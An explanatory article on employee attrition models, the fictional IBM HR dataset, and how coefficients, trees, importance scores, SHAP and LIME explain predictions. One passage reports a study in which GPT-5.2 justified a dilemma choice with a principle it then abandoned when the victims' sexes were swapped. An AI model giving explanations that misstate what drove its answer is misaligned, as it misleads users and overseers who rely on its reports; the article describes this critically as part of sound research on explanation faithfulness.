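# Explaining Attrition Predictions: Fine-Tuned Language Models and Feature Attribution in Retention and Termination Decisions

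## Predicting who will leave, and what counts as an explanation

Attrition is the departure of employees from an organisation. It is voluntary when the employee resigns and involuntary when the employer ends the contract, for example because of poor performance or a reorganisation. Retirement fits neither description well, and *Employee turnover prediction and retention policies design* (2017) treats it as a separate category. *Employee Attrition Prediction Using Machine Learning Models* (Alqahtani, Almagrabi and Alharbi, 2024), a review of the field, cites an estimate that losing and replacing someone who quits can cost more than one and a half times that person's annual salary. Many employers therefore try to predict resignations with statistical models fitted to personnel records.

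When such a model predicts that an employee is likely to leave, the manager who has to act on the prediction will usually want to know why, and the employee may too. Some models expose the arithmetic behind a score, while a language model can generate a written explanation. Either kind of explanation may differ from how the model actually reached its prediction.

### What the score means

An attrition model takes in an employee's record and puts out a probability. The record consists of features, which are single recorded items such as age, salary, overtime or years at the company. *A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics* (2023) defines the task as estimating

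P(Y = 1 | H),

where H is the employee's history over some period and Y equals 1 if the employee leaves. Developers fit the model to past records with known outcomes and then run it on current staff. An employer that wants a yes or no can set a cut-off, commonly 0.5. An employer with a limited budget may prefer to rank people by score and start at the top.

In *Explainable attrition risk scoring for managerial retention decisions in human resource analytics*, Pavithran and Vadivel (2026) intend their scores for ranking employees by risk. They suggest direct intervention for employees at highest risk and lighter engagement work for those at moderate risk. This makes sense only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about three in ten employees who score 0.3 actually leave. They adjusted their model's scores to calibrate them, and lowered its Brier score (the average squared gap between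 predicted probability and outcome, where zero is perfect) from 0.0387 to 0.0348.

A leaving-risk score estimates how likely an employee is to leave. Even a perfectly calibrated score does not measure whether the employer should dismiss someone, which ought to depend on things such as the quality of the person's work, their conduct, or whether the job still needs doing. An excellent engineer with three outside offers may score much higher than a poor one with none. A high score can support a retention decision, meaning a decision to spend effort or money on keeping someone, but it gives no comparable support to a termination decision. Some employers nevertheless use algorithmic scores when choosing whom to lay off.

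If the label "left" in the training records covers both people who resigned and people the company fired, the model learns in part to reproduce the company's past firings. Its score then combines a forecast of whether the employee will resign with a forecast of whether the company will fire them, and readers can't separate the two from the score alone. The forecast of firing also doesn't show that the past firings were justified.

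### The IBM dataset

Much of the research on attrition prediction uses one dataset, IBM HR Analytics Employee Attrition & Performance. Alqahtani and colleagues found that it was the most widely used dataset in studies from 2019 to early 2024, and *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) still uses it. It has 1,470 records, one per employee, and 35 columns. One column records whether each employee left (237, or 16.1%) or stayed (1,233). Another is an identification number, and three more hold the same value in every row, which leaves 30 usable features. These cover demographics, pay, job role, tenure and several kinds of satisfaction, each rated from 1 to 4.

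The first record, for example, describes a 41-year-old woman who left after six years at the company. She worked overtime and rated her job satisfaction at 4, the maximum. The second describes a 49-year-old man who stayed. He had been at the company for ten years, worked no overtime and rated his satisfaction at 2.

Neither person exists, because the dataset is invented. IBM's website called it "a fictional data set created by IBM data scientists", as quoted in tidymodels' *Job attrition*, a documentation page for users of the R programming language. The same wording appears in Baselight's *IBM HR Analytics Employee Attrition & Performance*, a copy of the dataset's page on the data-sharing site Kaggle. According to van Vulpen's *7 HR Data Sets for People Analytics*, IBM has since taken the original down. The AI Governance Lab's *Datasheet — RetainIQ Training Data (IBM HR Attrition)* notes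 that there is no documentation of how IBM's staff generated the records or decided which employees would leave.

This means the data can't be used to learn why people quit. *IBM Employee Attrition Analysis* (2020) set out to find "the main reasons why employees choose to resign" and singled out monthly income, age and the number of previous employers. But the employees in the file are fictional, so the analysis at most recovered patterns that IBM's data scientists had put there, on purpose or by accident. Yin, Lu and Mei (2026) are more careful in *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition*, which uses a relabelled derivative of the IBM data. They present their findings as properties of their model and treat their practical suggestions, such as cutting overtime, as hypotheses to test on real staff.

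The file is an especially poor guide to dismissals. Posit Academy's *IBM HR Analytics* defines the outcome column as "Has the employee left the company?", so resignations and firings are indistinguishable. The performance ratings don't help either, because no one in the fictional company is rated a poor performer. The scale nominally runs from 1 to 4, but the AI Governance Lab notes that only 3 and 4 occur.

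The IBM file also has no dates, so its 16.1% attrition figure is a share of records and cannot be read as an annual rate. *A transformer-based deep learning framework to predict employee attrition* explains that an attrition rate is normally the number of leavers in a period divided by the average headcount over that period. Without dates, a model fitted to the file learns to tell leavers from stayers in a snapshot, which is easier and less useful than forecasting who will resign in the next six months.

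Reported accuracies also need careful interpretation. A program that answered "stays" for every record in the IBM data would be right 83.9% of the time but would never find any leavers. Two studies in Pavithran and Vadivel's survey of earlier work reached 87% on the same data, a modest gain over that baseline. Another study in the survey reached 95%. A model built on more than 8,000 employees in financial services was between 61% and 67% accurate over a three-month window. The tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they are a reason to doubt that results on the IBM data carry over to a real workforce.

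The data remain useful for studying explanations. Researchers can use invented records as well as real ones to check whether an explanation matches a model's behaviour, because the match is a fact about the model. The check may be somewhat easier on such tidy data than on a real company's records.

One further invented employee will serve as a running example. Three items in the record stand out:

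| Feature | Example employee | IBM dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Overtime | Works overtime | 28% work overtime |
| Years at the company | 2 | 7 on average |
| Job satisfaction (1 to 4) | 1 | 2.7 on average |

The overtime share comes from Tayde's *IBM HR Attrition Analysis Report*, and the average tenure comes from *Can Large Language Model Predict Employee Attrition?* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). A few very long careers raise that average. The median is five years, and a quarter of the records show three years or fewer, so two years is short but not unusual. Most people who saw these three items would guess that the employee is about to leave, and would feel they knew why.

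### Two families of model

A conventional classifier learns from a table in which each row is an employee and each column a feature. Logistic regression, the simplest common example, multiplies each feature by a number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts employees by a series of questions, such as whether they work overtime. Gradient-boosted trees also combine many trees, but build each one to correct the errors of those before it. These tree methods are hard to beat on tabular data. *Integrating SAINT with Tree-Based Models* (Derrazi and Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami, 2026) compared them with SAINT, a neural network designed for tables, on 74,498 attrition records. Given one random leaver and one random stayer, the best tree model gave the leaver the higher score 85.3% of the time,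 against 84.3% for SAINT.

A fine-tuned language model starts as a large language model, which has learned from an enormous body of writing to continue text. Developers then train it further on examples of one task, in this case employee records paired with outcomes, as Ma and colleagues did with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Since the model reads text, someone first has to turn each row of the table into words, a step known as serialisation. The example employee might become "This employee works overtime, has been at the company for two years and reports low job satisfaction." The model's answer is also text, perhaps just "yes" or "no". The relevant difference from a random forest is that a language model can also produce a paragraph of reasons on request.

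### Transparent, faithful, plausible

People often call a model or an explanation "interpretable" without saying which of several properties they mean. Three are worth keeping apart.

Transparency is the degree to which a person can inspect and follow the computation that produced a prediction. Logistic regression on thirty features is very transparent, since anyone with a calculator could redo the sum. A random forest is less transparent. The one Ma and colleagues built has 200 trees of up to five levels, and so up to 6,400 end points. A person can read each tree, but hardly anyone could keep all of them in mind. Their GPT-3.5 model is even less transparent, because they trained and queried it through OpenAI's online service, which does not show customers the model's internal numbers, and those numbers would mean little to a reader anyway.

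Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what drove the model's prediction. Unlike transparency, it is a property of the explanation rather than the model, so an opaque model can in principle have a faithful explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical test, which is whether reading the explanation helps people predict the model's answers to similar cases. If a model rejects a record "because of overtime" and that explanation is faithful, someone who has read it should be better at guessing the model's answer for a similar record without overtime than someone who hasn't.

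Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader. It depends on the reader's beliefs about the world, which may not match what the model has learned.

The example employee shows how the last two can differ. Suppose a language model predicts that this person will leave and gives overtime, short tenure and low satisfaction as its reasons, to which few managers would object. An analyst then removes the overtime from the record and raises tenure to ten years and satisfaction to 4, but the model still predicts a departure. When the analyst restores the original record and changes only the employee's age, from the twenties to the forties, the prediction changes to "stay". These edited records, called counterfactuals, would together show that the prediction depended on age rather than on the stated reasons.

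That case is made up, but Mayne and colleagues found similar behavior in a real model. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a vehicle that would kill four men if it carried straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to carry straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. A reader of that answer alone would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. But when the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve into the four men, even though the same principle still required carrying straight on.

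A faithful explanation can also sound absurd, because it will include any quirk of the training data that the model relies on. That absurdity is useful because it alerts readers that something may be wrong with the model. A prediction can also be wrong even when the explanation describes perfectly how the model reached it.

Some explanations describe a whole model, for instance by ranking the features it relies on most across a dataset, while others account for a single prediction. Yin and colleagues produced both kinds for their neural network. Over the whole dataset, the most influential features included overtime, satisfaction with the work environment, marital status and age. For single records, they split the score into the amounts each feature had added or subtracted.

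Neither kind of explanation can replace the other. Overtime may rank first for the whole model yet lower the score of an employee who works none. A manager deciding whether to offer the example employee a lighter schedule needs to know what moved that employee's score, which the general ranking doesn't show. The ranking is more useful to an auditor, who would want to know that marital status and age carry so much weight in the model. A manager who saw only the breakdown for one employee, in which those two features happened to count for little, might not learn this.

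## Coefficients, decision trees and built-in importance scores

Some conventional classifiers need no separate explanation, because a person can read the whole calculation. The plainest case is logistic regression, where each feature x has a coefficient β, and β₀ is a constant:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

The odds are the probability of leaving divided by the probability of staying, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The model then converts the total into a probability:

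P(leaves) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

A total of zero gives 50%, a positive total gives more and a negative total gives less.

### A worked example

The following model is invented, and its coefficients come from no real data:

log-odds = −0.8 + 1.4 × overtime − 0.10 × years − 0.30 × satisfaction

Overtime counts as 1 for employees who work it and 0 for everyone else. For the example employee, with overtime, two years and a satisfaction rating of 1, the total is −0.8 + 1.4 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1, which gives a 52% probability of leaving. Without overtime, the total would be −1.3 and the probability 21%.

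Analysts often report a coefficient as an odds ratio, which is e raised to the power of the coefficient. For overtime this is e^1.4, or about 4, so working overtime multiplies the odds of leaving by about 4 whatever else is in the record. The probability of leaving rises by a smaller factor. For the example employee it rises from 21% to 52%, which is about two and a half times. For a colleague with twenty years at the company and a satisfaction rating of 4, it rises from 2% to 7%. The same odds ratio therefore adds 31 percentage points for the first employee and 5 for the second.

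The terms 1.4, −0.2 and −0.3 are the model's actual computation, so this explanation is faithful and doesn't need to be tested. Anyone with the formula can work out the model's answer to any edited record, and so would get a perfect score on the test that Mayne and colleagues propose. The formula shows that the model raises its score for people who work overtime, but not that overtime makes people leave.

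### Misreading a coefficient

Readers can still misread a faithful explanation. In the worked example, every employee gets a deduction for satisfaction because the scale starts at 1. The employee's very low satisfaction contributed −0.3, the smallest deduction possible, but a reader could take it as a reason to expect them to stay. A colleague who rates satisfaction at 4 gets −1.2. A contribution makes sense only when compared with another employee's or an average, which is why SHAP values measure contributions from a chosen baseline.

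A coefficient's size also depends on the feature's units. The overtime coefficient is fourteen times the size of the tenure coefficient, but it covers the whole difference between working overtime and not working it, while the tenure coefficient covers a single year. If the employer recorded tenure in months, the tenure coefficient would shrink to about −0.008 and every prediction would stay the same. To make coefficients comparable, analysts often rescale the features first. Benabou, Touhami and Sabri (2025), in *Predicting Employee Turnover Using Machine Learning Techniques*, gave every variable a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If 28% of staff work overtime and tenure has a standard deviation of six years, the same rescaling turns the invented model's coefficients into 0.63 for overtime and −0.60 for tenure, which are nearly equal. The rescaled coefficients are easier to compare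 but harder to explain to an employee, who is unlikely to think of tenure in standard deviations.

Some features are calculated from other data. *A Comparison of Modern Machine Learning Methods for Applied Attrition Modeling* (Hess, 2025) predicted resignations at a call centre partly from rolling averages of survey answers and from month-to-month percentage changes. When a feature is a three-month average, a one-point drop in this month's satisfaction moves the score by only a third of the coefficient. Pay often enters a model as a logarithm, so its coefficient applies to proportional changes. With a coefficient of −0.7 on the natural logarithm of salary, a 10% raise cuts the odds of leaving by about 6% for both a cleaner and a director, although the director's raise costs far more.

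The hardest problem comes from features that move together. The IBM dataset has separate columns for years at the company, years in the current role and years with the current manager, and people with a high value in one tend to have high values in the others. Suppose that everyone in a workforce has spent exactly 80% of their tenure in their current role. An analyst adds years in the role to the invented model, and the new fit has these two terms in place of −0.10 × years:

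+0.06 × years at the company − 0.20 × years in the role

The coefficient for tenure has changed sign, but every employee's score is the same as before, because 0.06 − (0.20 × 0.8) = −0.10. A manager might wrongly conclude from the new sign that long service now predicts leaving. Countless other pairs of coefficients would give the same scores and so fit the data equally well. In a real workforce the overlap is not perfect, so one pair does fit best, but perhaps only because of a few unusual employees. The new coefficient also has a different meaning, because it compares people who have been in their role equally long but joined the company at different times.

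Hess refitted the call-centre models on different months and different subsets of staff, and found that the ordinary logistic coefficients varied more than those from regularised regression, which penalises large coefficients. The coefficient closest to statistical significance, for the number of satisfaction surveys an employee had taken, averaged 0.86 in size with a standard deviation of 0.65. Hess advises removing strongly correlated features before fitting. This makes the remaining coefficients more stable, but each then includes some of the effect of the removed features, so its label is less exact.

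A coefficient also describes a straight-line relationship, which the workforce may not follow. *Machine learning with real-world HR data* (Heidemann, Hülter and Tekieli, 2024) examines resignations at a German federal agency with about 20,000 employees. Its random forest predicted the most resignations among people with either short or long tenure and the fewest in between. The predicted risk fell with age for men and rose with age for women. A single coefficient for age would average the two trends. It would probably be positive, and therefore wrong for men, because most of the agency's staff are women. The coefficient would still describe the model accurately, even though the model had missed the difference between men and women.

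### Reading a single tree

A decision tree can represent such patterns because it can apply different tests to different employees. Suppose a tree first splits employees by whether they work overtime. It then splits those who do by whether they have been at the company for less than three years, and splits the recent arrivals by whether their satisfaction is 2 or lower. The example employee meets all three conditions and reaches an end point, or leaf. If 11 of the 20 past employees in that leaf left the company, the tree's score for the example employee is 55%.

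The path from the top of the tree to the leaf fully explains the score, and it is faithful for the same reason a coefficient is. A feature that is not on the path had no effect on this employee's prediction. Even changing a feature on the path may leave the score the same. For example, if the neighbouring leaf, for people with higher satisfaction, also had a score of 55%, raising the example employee's satisfaction would change nothing. A reader also has to look at the other branches to find out what would change the prediction.

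Small trees are easy to read but often unstable, since changing a few records can change the first split and with it the rest of the tree. A tree may also fail to split at all. Some of the trees that Hess fitted to the call-centre data never developed full branches, and Hess left the feature rankings from those trees out of the analysis.

### Importance scores for forests and boosted trees

A forest has too many trees to read one by one, so software usually reports feature importance, a score for how much the model relies on each feature across a whole dataset.

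Impurity importance is based on the measure used to choose a decision tree's splits. The Gini impurity of a group is 1 − p² − q², where p is the share who left and q the share who stayed. It is zero when everyone in the group did the same thing and 0.5 when half left and half stayed. Suppose 16 of 100 employees left, which gives an impurity of 0.269. Of the 28 who work overtime, 9 left, and of the other 72, 7 left. These two groups have impurities of 0.436 and 0.176, and their average, weighted by size, is 0.249. Splitting on overtime therefore reduces impurity by 0.020, and this reduction is credited to overtime. The software adds up the reductions from all of a feature's splits, giving less weight to splits that few employees reach, and averages the result over the trees. XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, has a similar score called gain, which measures how much a feature's splits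 reduce the model's prediction error.

This method favours features with many different values. Overtime allows only one split, while a daily pay rate with hundreds of values allows hundreds, and in a small group of employees one of those will probably separate leavers from stayers by luck. Benabou and colleagues' results on the IBM data are consistent with this bias. The leading features in their random forest were monthly income, age, total working years and daily rate, all of which take many values. In their logistic regression, overtime, department and marital status stood out alongside income. They did not test for the bias, and daily rate might have a real effect that a linear model misses. An analyst can check by adding a column of random numbers and seeing which real features rank below it. This check matters more when low importance is a reason for dropping a feature, as it was in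 their study.

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model's predictions become when the analyst shuffles one column, so that each employee gets someone else's value. If a forest misclassifies 10% of employees normally and 12% after the overtime column is shuffled, overtime has an importance of 1.2, the ratio of the two error rates. Heidemann and colleagues used this version, and commuting distance and sickness days were among the top three features. When the analyst uses employees who were not in the training data, chance splits on a many-valued feature add little to its importance, because they do not improve predictions for new people. On the training data they can still raise its importance, since the model has partly memorised those records.

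Correlated features distort both kinds of score. If the data has three tenure columns, some trees will split on one and some on another, so the impurity score for tenure is divided among them and each column looks less important. With permutation, when the analyst shuffles years at the company, the forest can still get much the same information from years in the role, so its accuracy barely falls. The same happens when years in the role is shuffled, so both columns can look unimportant even though the model would do much worse without the pair. Shuffling also creates impossible records, such as someone with two years at the company and fifteen in their current role, and the model's predictions for these are weak evidence of how it behaves on real staff. Shuffling all the tenure columns together avoids most of these problems, but gives only one score for the whole group.

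An importance score ranks features for the whole model, so it does not explain any one person's prediction. Heidemann and colleagues point out that it also has no direction, so a high rank for commuting distance does not show whether a long commute raises or lowers the predicted risk. In their forest, the predicted risk rose with distance up to about 15 kilometres and then slowly declined.

### Additive models

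Additive models keep the readable sum of logistic regression but replace its straight lines with curves. In the notation of Koike (2026), in *BAM*, the model is

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

where g(y) is the log-odds when the task is to predict leaving or staying. Each f is a function of one feature, which an analyst can draw as a graph. To explain a score, a reader finds the employee's value on each graph, reads off the number and adds the numbers up. Tenure could add 0.6 at two years, subtract 0.4 at ten and add 0.3 at twenty-five, which no single coefficient could do. The model can also include functions of two features at once, such as age and sex, and so could represent the opposite age trends at the German agency.

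The explainable boosting machine is a widely used model of this kind. It fits many small boosted trees, one feature at a time, and adds up each feature's trees into a single curve. Like the coefficients in logistic regression, these curves are the model itself, so nobody has to check whether they represent it faithfully.

Koike argues that the fitted functions are often so jagged that a practitioner cannot interpret them or compare them with what is known about the subject. If the curve for tenure jumps at 4.5 years and drops back at 5, a manager can see exactly what the model does but cannot tell whether it makes sense. Koike's alternative allows each function of two features only a single smooth hill or valley. On a dataset of diabetes indicators, this restricted model reached an AUC of 0.824, against 0.831 for an explainable boosting machine with pairs of features. AUC, the area under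 the curve, is the chance that a model scores a random positive case, here a person with diabetes, above a random negative one.

### Whether transparency costs accuracy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when a decision greatly affects someone's life, developers should build a model that people can understand instead of building an opaque one and explaining it afterwards. An explanation that is simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, and a person who reads the explanation for one employee usually can't tell whether it matches the model in that case. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated to understand or proprietary, so a simple logistic regression would count as one if a vendor kept its coefficients secret.

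*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) holds that interpretable models generally do not make many more mistakes than other models, which makes the argument more attractive. It also holds that most algorithms reach similar accuracy on tabular data. One possible reason for the similar accuracy is that many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. If there are many good models, there is a fair chance that at least one is simple.

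Some comparisons on personnel data support this. On the IBM data, Benabou and colleagues found almost no difference between logistic regression and a random forest. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of models for tabular data, includes a dataset on whether data scientists will change jobs. On that dataset, an explainable boosting machine came within half a percentage point of XGBoost. These figures are for tuned ensembles, which average several versions of a model and are harder to interpret than a single version. The best result on the same dataset in *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) was about 0.814, from a system that combines many models, though the two studies may have split the data differently.

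Added complexity can even make predictions worse. Derrazi and Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami fed the internal representations of their neural network, SAINT, into a boosted-tree model called LightGBM. Its AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.843, and predictions became harder to trace to the original features.

The German agency is the main counterexample, as the AUC figures show:

| Data | Logistic or linear model | Explainable boosting machine | Random forest | XGBoost |
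|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, invented (Benabou and colleagues) | 0.839 | not tested | 0.845 | 0.830 |
| Data scientists' job changes (Erickson and colleagues) | 0.796 | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| German federal agency (Heidemann and colleagues) | 0.77 | not tested | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Heidemann and colleagues used one record per employee per month to predict who would resign within six months. Fewer than 1% of the records were followed by a resignation in that time. On the last six months of data, the random forest caught 54% of the records that preceded a resignation, compared with 9% for the logistic regression and 15% for a single decision tree. But the forest also produced more false alarms, 2,800 compared with 565 for the tree. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no such gap between the models because they used simulated data, which may be simpler than data from a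 real workforce.

Results on real data from the call centre are similar but less clear. Hess found that XGBoost caught 21% of leavers and logistic regression 6%, although the difference in their rankings across the monthly datasets was not statistically significant. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. When Hess lowered XGBoost's cut-off from 50% to 10% in one set of predictions, the share of leavers it caught rose from 19% to 42%, while the share of its warnings that were correct fell only from 26% to 21%. A model that catches few leavers at the usual cut-off may therefore rank people better than it seems to. The ten-point gap in AUC at the German agency is stronger evidence than the difference between 54% and 9%, because AUC does not depend on a cut-off.

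Part of that gap may come from how the test was designed. The training data ran to June 2020, the test data began in July, and each label covered the following six months. Unless the researchers left an interval between the two periods, someone who resigned in September would appear as a leaver in both datasets. A forest could then partly identify that person from an unusual combination of age, commuting distance and number of children, which a logistic regression is much less able to do.

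The larger limitation is that Heidemann and colleagues tested no additive model. They attribute the forest's advantage to curved relationships and to differences between groups of employees, and an additive model that includes pairs of features can represent many of these. Their result is good evidence that linear models and single trees can be less accurate than a forest on real attrition data, but it does not show that every transparent model would be. An employer could test this on its own workforce by fitting an explainable boosting machine alongside the forest. If the two score about the same, the employer has little reason to choose the forest.

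Heidemann and colleagues kept their forest and then applied explanation methods to it, including SHAP. They consider this justified when transparent models predict too poorly, but advise caution about using such explanations to justify decisions about individual employees.

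## SHAP and LIME applied to conventional classifiers

Importance scores describe a forest as a whole. To explain the prediction for one employee, an analyst can use feature attribution, which divides that prediction into contributions from each feature. The best-known methods, SHAP and LIME, both work on a finished model without changing it.

### Shapley values

SHAP uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for how much the payout changes when they join. A player's share is the average of these changes over every possible order. SHAP treats an attrition model's features as the players and the predicted risk as the payout.

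Suppose a model uses only two features and gives these risks:

| | Satisfaction not low | Satisfaction low |
|---|---|---|
| No overtime | 10% | 15% |
| Overtime | 25% | 50% |

An employee who works overtime and has low satisfaction scores 50%, 40 points above a colleague with neither feature. If overtime is added first, it raises the score by 15 points and low satisfaction raises it by another 25. If low satisfaction is added first, it raises the score by 5 points and overtime raises it by another 35. Averaged over the two orders, overtime contributes 25 points and low satisfaction 15, which together make up the 40-point difference.

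For any number of features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, it is always one half.

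A feature's contribution differs from the effect of changing that feature. Removing overtime alone would cut this employee's score from 50% to 15%, a drop of 35 points, but overtime's contribution is only 25 points. The two figures differ because the two features together add 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula splits those 20 points equally between them.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and showed that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get a contribution of zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features. But these conditions don't settle how to compute v(S), the model's score when only the features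 in S are known, and different choices give different explanations.

### The choice of baseline

For a linear model, if the baseline is the average employee, each contribution is the coefficient times the difference between the employee's value and the average. With the invented logistic model from the previous section and the averages in the IBM data, the example employee's contributions are:

| Feature | Coefficient | Employee | Average | Contribution to log-odds |
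|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtime | 1.4 | 1 | 0.28 | +1.01 |
| Years at the company | −0.10 | 2 | 7 | +0.50 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.30 | 1 | 2.7 | +0.51 |

The average employee's log-odds are −1.92, a probability of about 13%. Adding the three contributions brings the log-odds to 0.10, a probability of 52%, which is the model's score for the example employee. Low satisfaction now correctly counts as raising the score, whereas its raw term was negative (−0.3).

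A different baseline gives a different explanation of the same score. Suppose the employee's teammates all work overtime and have been there for two years too, but rate their satisfaction at 4. With a teammate as the baseline, overtime and tenure contribute nothing and satisfaction contributes +0.90. Both explanations are correct, but the first shows why this person scores higher than the average employee and the second shows why they score higher than their teammates.

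Some baselines are poor because they make attributions depend on how the data are coded. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a linear model with a baseline of zero for every feature. Being male contributed nothing when the data coded men as 0, and −10 when it coded them as 1, although the two versions made identical predictions. An average baseline avoids this problem, but it may describe an impossible person, such as someone with an overtime value of 0.28 when the only possible values are 0 (no) and 1 (yes). Analysts therefore often compare the employee with many real colleagues in turn and average the results.

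### Filling in missing features

Most models can't score an employee whose satisfaction is unknown, so the analyst has to supply satisfaction values. Suppose the two-feature model above scores 100 employees, of whom 30 have both overtime and low satisfaction, 10 have only overtime, 10 have only low satisfaction and 50 have neither. The average score is 24%.

The interventional method draws the missing values from the whole workforce. Since 40 of the 100 employees have low satisfaction, an employee gets a score of 35% if we know only that they work overtime. The conditional method draws the missing values only from employees who match what we know. Of the 40 employees who work overtime, 30 have low satisfaction, so the score is about 44%.

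The two methods differ most when the model ignores a feature that is correlated with one it uses. Suppose again that everyone has spent exactly 80% of their years at the company in their current role, and that the model uses only years at the company. The interventional method assigns the full +0.50 to years at the company and zero to years in the role. The conditional method assigns +0.25 to each, because either value can be calculated from the other.

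Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, starting with the highest Shapley value. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking than the conditional one. In a second experiment, they simulated patients' responses to a drug from the activity of 40 out of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it gave credit to genes that the model did not use but that were correlated with genes it did use.

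The interventional method better suits an employee who asks why a model gave them a high score, because the question is about the model. The conditional method may still help an auditor, because sex can receive a conditional contribution even after an employer removes it from the data, if the model can infer it from other features.

Researchers still disagree about whether the interventional or the conditional method should be the norm. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional method for almost all uses, because the conditional one treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional method for risk management. They object that the interventional method scores combinations of features that never occur, a problem it shares with permutation importance. The name "interventional" can mislead,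 because the method changes only the model's inputs and doesn't show what would happen if the employer cut someone's overtime.

### TreeSHAP

With 30 features there are more than a billion possible groups of features, so Lundberg and Lee proposed KernelSHAP, which works on any model but usually estimates the contributions from a sample of the groups. TreeSHAP works only on tree models and computes the contributions without sampling. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues introduced it in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) and estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney-disease dataset with little noise.

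TreeSHAP is fast because it exploits the structure of trees. The feature contributions for a forest are the average of those for its trees. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) shows that the contributions for a single tree are the sum of those for its paths from top to leaf. A path with five splits tests at most five features, which form at most 32 groups.

TreeSHAP has two common versions. The interventional version computes exact SHAP values relative to a background group of employees that the analyst chooses, but a small group may represent the workforce poorly. The path-dependent version needs no background group. Instead, when a feature is left out of the calculation, this version follows both branches of any split on that feature and weights them by the number of training employees who went each way.

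The result of the path-dependent version can depend on the order of the splits. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, built two trees that gave identical predictions for every input and found that path-dependent TreeSHAP ranked their features differently. The interventional values were the same for both trees. The workforce of 100 shows how this happens. One tree could split on overtime first and another on satisfaction first, and both would give the employee with both features a score of 50%:

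| Method | Starting risk | Overtime | Low satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with one colleague who has neither | 10% | +25 | +15 |
| Interventional, either tree | 24% | +16 | +10 |
| Conditional, either tree | 24% | +14 | +12 |
| Path-dependent, overtime split first | 24% | +20 | +6 |
| Path-dependent, satisfaction split first | 24% | +10 | +16 |

In the last row, low satisfaction overtakes overtime, although no prediction has changed. According to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026), the path-dependent version is still the most widely used because it is efficient. An employer that must explain individual scores would do better to use the interventional version and record which colleagues formed the background.

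### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around one record. For an employee, it works as follows:

1. The software makes several thousand altered copies of the employee's record.
2. It runs the original model on every copy and notes the scores.
3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the real record and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
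4. It fits a linear model to the scores, in which close copies count for more, and usually limits the model to a few features.
5. It reports the coefficients of this linear model as the explanation.

The common LIME software for tabular data also sorts each numerical feature into quartiles by default. The explanation for the example employee would therefore refer to "three years or fewer" at the company, the lowest quartile in the IBM data, rather than to the employee's actual two years.

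The neighbourhood width σ can change LIME's coefficients. Suppose LIME explains the employee who scores 50% in the two-feature model by switching each feature on and off. If the neighbourhood is very wide, all four combinations count about equally, and the coefficients are 25 points for overtime and 15 for low satisfaction. If it is very narrow, the copies with one change far outweigh the copy with two, and the coefficients approach 35 and 25, the effects of removing each feature alone. Lundberg and Lee found weights that always yield Shapley values, and KernelSHAP uses them. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee Shapley values, and its contributions need not add up to the prediction.

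Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fit badly if the original model curves sharply near the record. Analysts can check the fit by measuring how well the linear model reproduces the original model's scores for the altered copies, and can publish the result with the explanation.

LIME can expose serious faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of new messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. An attrition model could make a similar mistake by relying on a code that the personnel office enters only after someone resigns.

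### Tests against the model

If an attribution is faithful, changing the features it ranks highest should move the prediction more than changing random ones. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) ran this test on models that predict how goods travel. Deleting the five features that SHAP ranked highest moved the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average and changed 22.5% of the predicted classes. Deleting LIME's top five moved the probabilities by 16.3 points and changed 17.8% of the classes, while deleting five random features moved the probabilities by 4.7 points and changed 5.2%. The gap remained when the researchers kept all the yes-or-no features at valid values, so impossible inputs do not explain the gap.

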